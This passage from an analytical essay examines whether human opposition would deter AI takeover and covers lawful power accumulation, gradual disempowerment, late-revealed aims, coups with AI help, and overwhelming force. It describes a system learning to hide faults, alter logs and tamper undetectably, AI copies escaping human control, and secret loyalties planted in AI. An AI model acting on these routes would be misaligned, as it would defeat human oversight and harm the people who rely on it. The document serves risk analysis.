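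The same weakness can put defenders at risk. If an organisation relies on an AI system to detect intruders, intruders who obtain that system can practise against it in private while it stays the same. The Go results therefore support the view that a determined opponent can make success much harder, even for a system that is superhuman at the contest, but which side benefits depends on who can study the other without being studied in return.

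## Routes to power that avoid or delay opposition

Opponents make it hard to take power from people who want to keep it, but power can change hands in other ways. In the takeover example, the bidder might become the company's main lender and supplier, until the owners could not run the business without it. The owners might let the bidder make more and more of their decisions because it makes good ones. They might learn what it wants only a week before the deciding vote, or one of them might invite it in to defeat the others. An AI system could gain power by any of these routes, and each weakens a different part of the adversarial claim.

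### Earning power within the law

In a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024), which examines when an AI system would have good reason to seek power, Matthew Barnett argued for lawful means over violence. He suggested that a system with its own goals could campaign for the right to own what it earns, sell its services and spend the proceeds as it liked. A violent takeover, he argued, uses up resources and gives everyone else a reason to fight back, including other AI systems whose goals would suffer. The plan might also leak, and a system that lost could expect people to shut it down.

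As an invented example, suppose a system could achieve 60% of its aims by lawful trade. A successful takeover would achieve 85%, because the system would lose 15% to fighting, and a failed one would achieve nothing. The system should attack only if its chance of success is above about 71% (60 divided by 85). Barnett added that the gains from a takeover may shrink as it becomes easier, since an AI has little to fear from people it could easily defeat. If lawful trade would achieve 95% of its aims and the system would lose only 2% to fighting, it would need about a 97% chance of success.

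The premise that a bid for power meets adaptive opponents doesn't hold when an AI system gains power by selling its services. Customers hand over their money willingly, so each sale is cooperative work. The system's record of useful work would then be good evidence of how much power it could gain, which also weakens the adversarial argument's conclusion. But Barnett's reasoning supports part of the argument, since in his account peaceful gain is the better choice largely because opponents make force expensive.

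*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of power, which helps to explain why people might not resist. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and *power-over* is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to by becoming rich, and the patients gain some as well. Bales notes that AI systems could likewise gain a great deal of power-to without anyone else losing any. The systems might still deprive people of scarce land or energy by buying it up, or use their wealth to gain power over people.

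AI-owned businesses could face opposition from competitors, who would try to win the same customers from the start, and later from governments. If these businesses held 1% of the world's capital and grew by 20% a year while all other capital grew by 3%, they would own 10% after about 16 years and half after 30. If a tax held their growth to 5% from the beginning, reaching half would take about 240 years. Governments would have time to anticipate this, and a strong motive to tax or confiscate the wealth of owners who cannot vote. An AI system might respond by lobbying, but even legal lobbying is a contest with opponents. The route also has to begin with a change in the law, or with people who hold property on the system's behalf, because AI systems are themselves property.

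Readers of Carlsmith's essay disagreed about whether it would be good news if AI systems gained power peacefully. One imagined AI systems that persuade politicians to legalise heat pollution, build self-replicating factories across the ocean floor and boil the oceans. Barnett considered this effectively a violent takeover, but he conceded that his argument did not address a future in which people voluntarily hand over control. He also argued that a peaceful takeover would be much better than a violent one and not very bad in itself. He imagined silicon robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do, and saw no more reason to object if they lawfully earned most of the world's wealth than if a group of humans did.

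Another commenter replied that people would have created these systems and would therefore be responsible for what kind of beings gained so much influence. A third observed that war was also costly and compromise also beneficial for modern humans and Neanderthals, yet the Neanderthals died out.

This is mostly a disagreement about values, but it affects how reassuring the adversarial claim is. If Barnett is right, opposition obstructs the harmful way of gaining power and leaves open a fairly harmless one. If he is wrong, both ways are dangerous, and opposition protects people only from the more conspicuous one.

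### Handing over decisions one at a time

People could also lose power without any AI system trying to gain it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour had long been about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI systems do most of the work, this dependence disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and workers who are no longer needed gain nothing by striking.

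Competition drives the transfer. Suppose that having people review an AI system's decisions adds 4% to a firm's costs, and that firms in the industry make a 3% profit. Once its rivals drop the review and cut their prices to match, a firm that keeps it loses money. Every manager might prefer that all firms keep the review, yet each has a reason to drop it. Kulveit and colleagues expected those who resist such pressure to be replaced by those who do not, in which case the rivalry that would obstruct a bid for power instead removes the people most inclined to object.

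They also expected the pressure to spread. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might restrain them. People will also invest less in learning skills that they expect AI to take over, so fewer of them will be able to take the work back.

People may find it hard to recognise the change as a contest between humans and AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win business but their work reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy could drift away from what people want, even with a person nominally in charge of each team.

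The premise about opponents concerns bids for power, so it does not apply to gradual transfer, in which nobody makes one. There is also no secret plan to discover, so there is no risk of detection.

How much people would lose is a separate matter. Bales distinguished three kinds of disempowerment:

- *Domination*: AI systems use illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they cannot get food or shelter.
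- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

In Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, people stay rich while their share of the economy, and of the decisions in it, keeps falling. In their extreme scenario, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't meet their basic needs.

Bales concluded that radical disempowerment by AI systems that actively seize power requires strong assumptions. Systems with modest goals need only modest resources, so the most severe outcomes are likely mainly if some systems have long-term, large-scale goals. Domination also requires abilities within a range he called the "Goldilocks zone". A weak system cannot control people, and a very strong one may not need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. He considered the existing arguments for such extreme assumptions speculative.

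But Bales left open what many systems with narrow goals might do in combination, and a gradual transfer of power depends on their combined effect. He also described a case in which opposition only partly protects people. In it, humans keep the Earth because their weapons deter an attack, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People would survive and might live well, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation became.

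### Whether people would take the decisions back

People who lose by a gradual transfer of power could oppose it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objected that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of control but hardly any that slows it down. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have struck for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thought resistance might be stronger this time because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. He also expected countries with different laws and institutions to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

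The historical examples show that people resist, but they are poor evidence that resistance works. Jedlička acknowledged that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expected people whose jobs depend on AI companies to form a powerful bloc against the resistance. He read Kulveit and colleagues as assuming that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution.

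People can also withdraw permission quietly, as a company does when it cancels a contract. Sienicki and Sienicki pointed out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. They therefore counted humanity as permanently disempowered only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. For example, if the chance of losing influence is 40%, and the chance of never recovering it once lost is 25%, the chance of permanent disempowerment is 10%.

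The second of these probabilities may rise the longer people delegate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more, and people lose the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the results. A hospital that lets an AI system plan its operations can return to the old method a week later, but after ten years it may have no staff left who know how. Opposition would then be most effective early, when people have lost little and have the least reason to resist.

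### Aims that people recognise late

A system may instead have aims that people would resist, but do ordinary work until the very end. A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay explained how training might produce such a system even if its developers wanted only help with short tasks.

Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software and rewards it for good results in the first hour of use. The system may learn to write good software, but it may also learn to hide faults, alter logs or fake user reports, since these also earn the reward. Some weeks later, the company discovers the tampering and uses those cases in training as examples of what to avoid. The system might learn to stop tampering, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that the company would never discover. In the second case, it has acquired a concern with the distant future, although nobody gave it a long-term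 task. Each further correction removes only the failures that people can detect.

The same thing can happen through selection among many systems. Suppose 95% of them tamper whenever it brings a quick reward, and 5% have long-term goals and behave well until they can get away with more. If each review removes half of the first group and none of the second, the systems with long-term goals make up 63% of those left after five reviews. The company would see fewer incidents after each review.

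Another reader doubted that tampering could stay hidden for so long. Covering it up almost perfectly would be difficult even for a very capable system, and a company losing money because its software secretly fails has a reason to look for the real cause. Others expected companies to settle for whatever makes the visible problem go away, especially if most of the eventual harm would fall on other people. The disagreement is partly about who a hidden fault would harm, since companies investigate fraud by their own staff much more eagerly than they reduce pollution that drifts elsewhere.

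A system might also start with no aim of taking over. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* notes that a path to takeover could begin with a system that wants only somewhat more freedom or resources, or better odds of survival. Even a perfect reading of the system's intentions at that stage would reveal no plan to take over. Carlsmith expected the later stages to involve systems that aim at takeover directly.

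This route shortens the part of a project that opponents contest. In the invented example, opposition multiplies the difficulty of a one-month project by 2 and that of a three-year project by 32, so a three-year plan contested throughout requires the ability to complete 96 years of cooperative work. If people resist only in the last month, the plan requires roughly 35 months of cooperative work plus the equivalent of two more, or about three years. So even on the stronger reading of "harder", on which opposition matters more for longer plans, opposition gives little protection against a plan that is contested only at the end.

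Opposition returns in that last step, and years of writing software may have prepared the system badly for it. The step may still be easy if the system already runs the company's security and backups, but if people kept control of those, it would face prepared defenders.

### Human allies

An AI system that lacks money, legal rights and a public position could work with people who have them. For the system, most of this work would be cooperative, since the ally wants the help. The person might also be the one seeking power, with the system just a tool. In that case, the person can supply both the strategy and the authority to carry it out.

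Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argued in *Misalignment or misuse?* that this danger grows as developers get better at making AI do what they want. They considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. If AGI has goals its makers did not intend, it may take power for itself. If it reliably serves its makers, a few people could use it to take control of everyone else, either secretly or by manipulating the public into accepting them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung thought that many current methods of making AI follow human intentions plausibly increase the risk of such misuse.

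*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI systems that do those people's jobs would remove this check. The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems loyal to him. Someone involved in building AI systems could give them a secret loyalty before an army or government adopts them. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

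The fewer people a coup needs, the more likely it is that all of them will cooperate. If it needs 100 people, and each has a 3% chance of refusing or informing on the others, there is only a 5% chance that all of them cooperate. If AI systems do the work of 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five all cooperate rises to 86%. The plotters would also have fewer officers to win over once the coup began, which Singh considered the main difficulty in most coups.

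A bid for power that has human allies still meets resistance, but the allies change who has to overcome it and from what starting position. Rival officials, courts, foreign governments and companies with their own AI could all resist, and inspectors might find an AI system's hidden loyalty before anyone relied on the system.

If the AI system wants power for itself, it still has to get rid of its ally at some point. The ally will oppose this, but may be in a poor position to resist. For example, a ruler who has replaced his army with an AI system no longer has the soldiers who might have protected him from it.

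### Winning despite opposition

A different reply is that people would resist but would be too weak for it to matter. Their opposition would still make the project harder, but only slightly. Holden Karnofsky made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), where he argued that AI systems would not need to be much cleverer than people. By his estimate, the computers needed to train the first system with roughly human abilities could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He thought the copies could win if they worked together against humanity.

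The size of such a force matters less than its lead over the opposing force. In the ratio formula with an *m* of 1, an attacker with a hundredfold lead has a 99% chance of winning. If the defenders' own AI reduces that lead to twofold, the chance falls to 67%. The copies would also start out on computers that people own and can switch off, so they would have to escape human control before they could use their full strength.

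Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assumed from the outset that an AI system could dominate humanity, and considered whether it would want to. In reply to the objection that an AI might lose more than it gains by disempowering humanity, they argued that a sufficiently superior system would find the task easy and so would lose little. This argument gives no reason to expect that a system will reach that level.

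Carlsmith examined the step from ability to choice more closely in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He compared an AI system's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. Four attitudes matter besides the chance of success, *p*:

- *Ambition* (*A*): how much the system values the power it would gain.
- *Inhibition* (*I*): how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way.
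- *Failure aversion* (*F*): how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.
- *Satisfaction* (*S*): how good the best alternative is.

His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has to consider how much she likes her present life, whether she minds lying and stealing, and what would happen if the police caught her. If all four attitudes can be measured on one scale, seizing power is the better choice when

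*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

With invented values of 100 for ambition, 20 for inhibition, 50 for failure aversion and 40 for satisfaction, a system needs a chance of success above 69%. If it could take over very easily and in many ways, failure aversion would hardly matter, because failure would be so unlikely. Inhibition would matter less too, because the system could look for a method it does not mind. If it would reject nine methods out of ten, it has a 27% chance of finding an acceptable one among three, but 99.5% among fifty. It then only needs to value the power more than the alternative. Carlsmith thought that classic arguments about AI risk reach their conclusion so quickly because they assume a system in this position.

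If takeover is not so easy, a prediction has to account for all of these attitudes, and opposition can help even when it would not reliably win. Defenders who close off some methods and make the others riskier may persuade a system not to try, but only if it has something to lose.

Carlsmith found it disturbingly plausible, but not certain, that the first superintelligent system would be able to take over easily if AI improved very fast. Some slightly weaker AI systems would already have improved computer security or would be monitoring the new system, and competing companies would have powerful systems of their own. Large numbers of fast AI systems only somewhat more capable than humans might be able to hold back the superintelligent one.

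Many of the defenders in this case would be AI systems, which might join the attacker or start seeking power separately. The owners in the takeover example face less of this risk. Carlsmith thought that designing some systems without long-term goals could avoid the problem in those systems, and that tools whose workings people can check would also help. Still, he expected that on the present course humanity's safety would come to depend on restricting what powerful AI systems can do, on their choosing not to seek power, or on both. How much opposition an ambitious system met would then depend partly on the loyalty of other AI systems.
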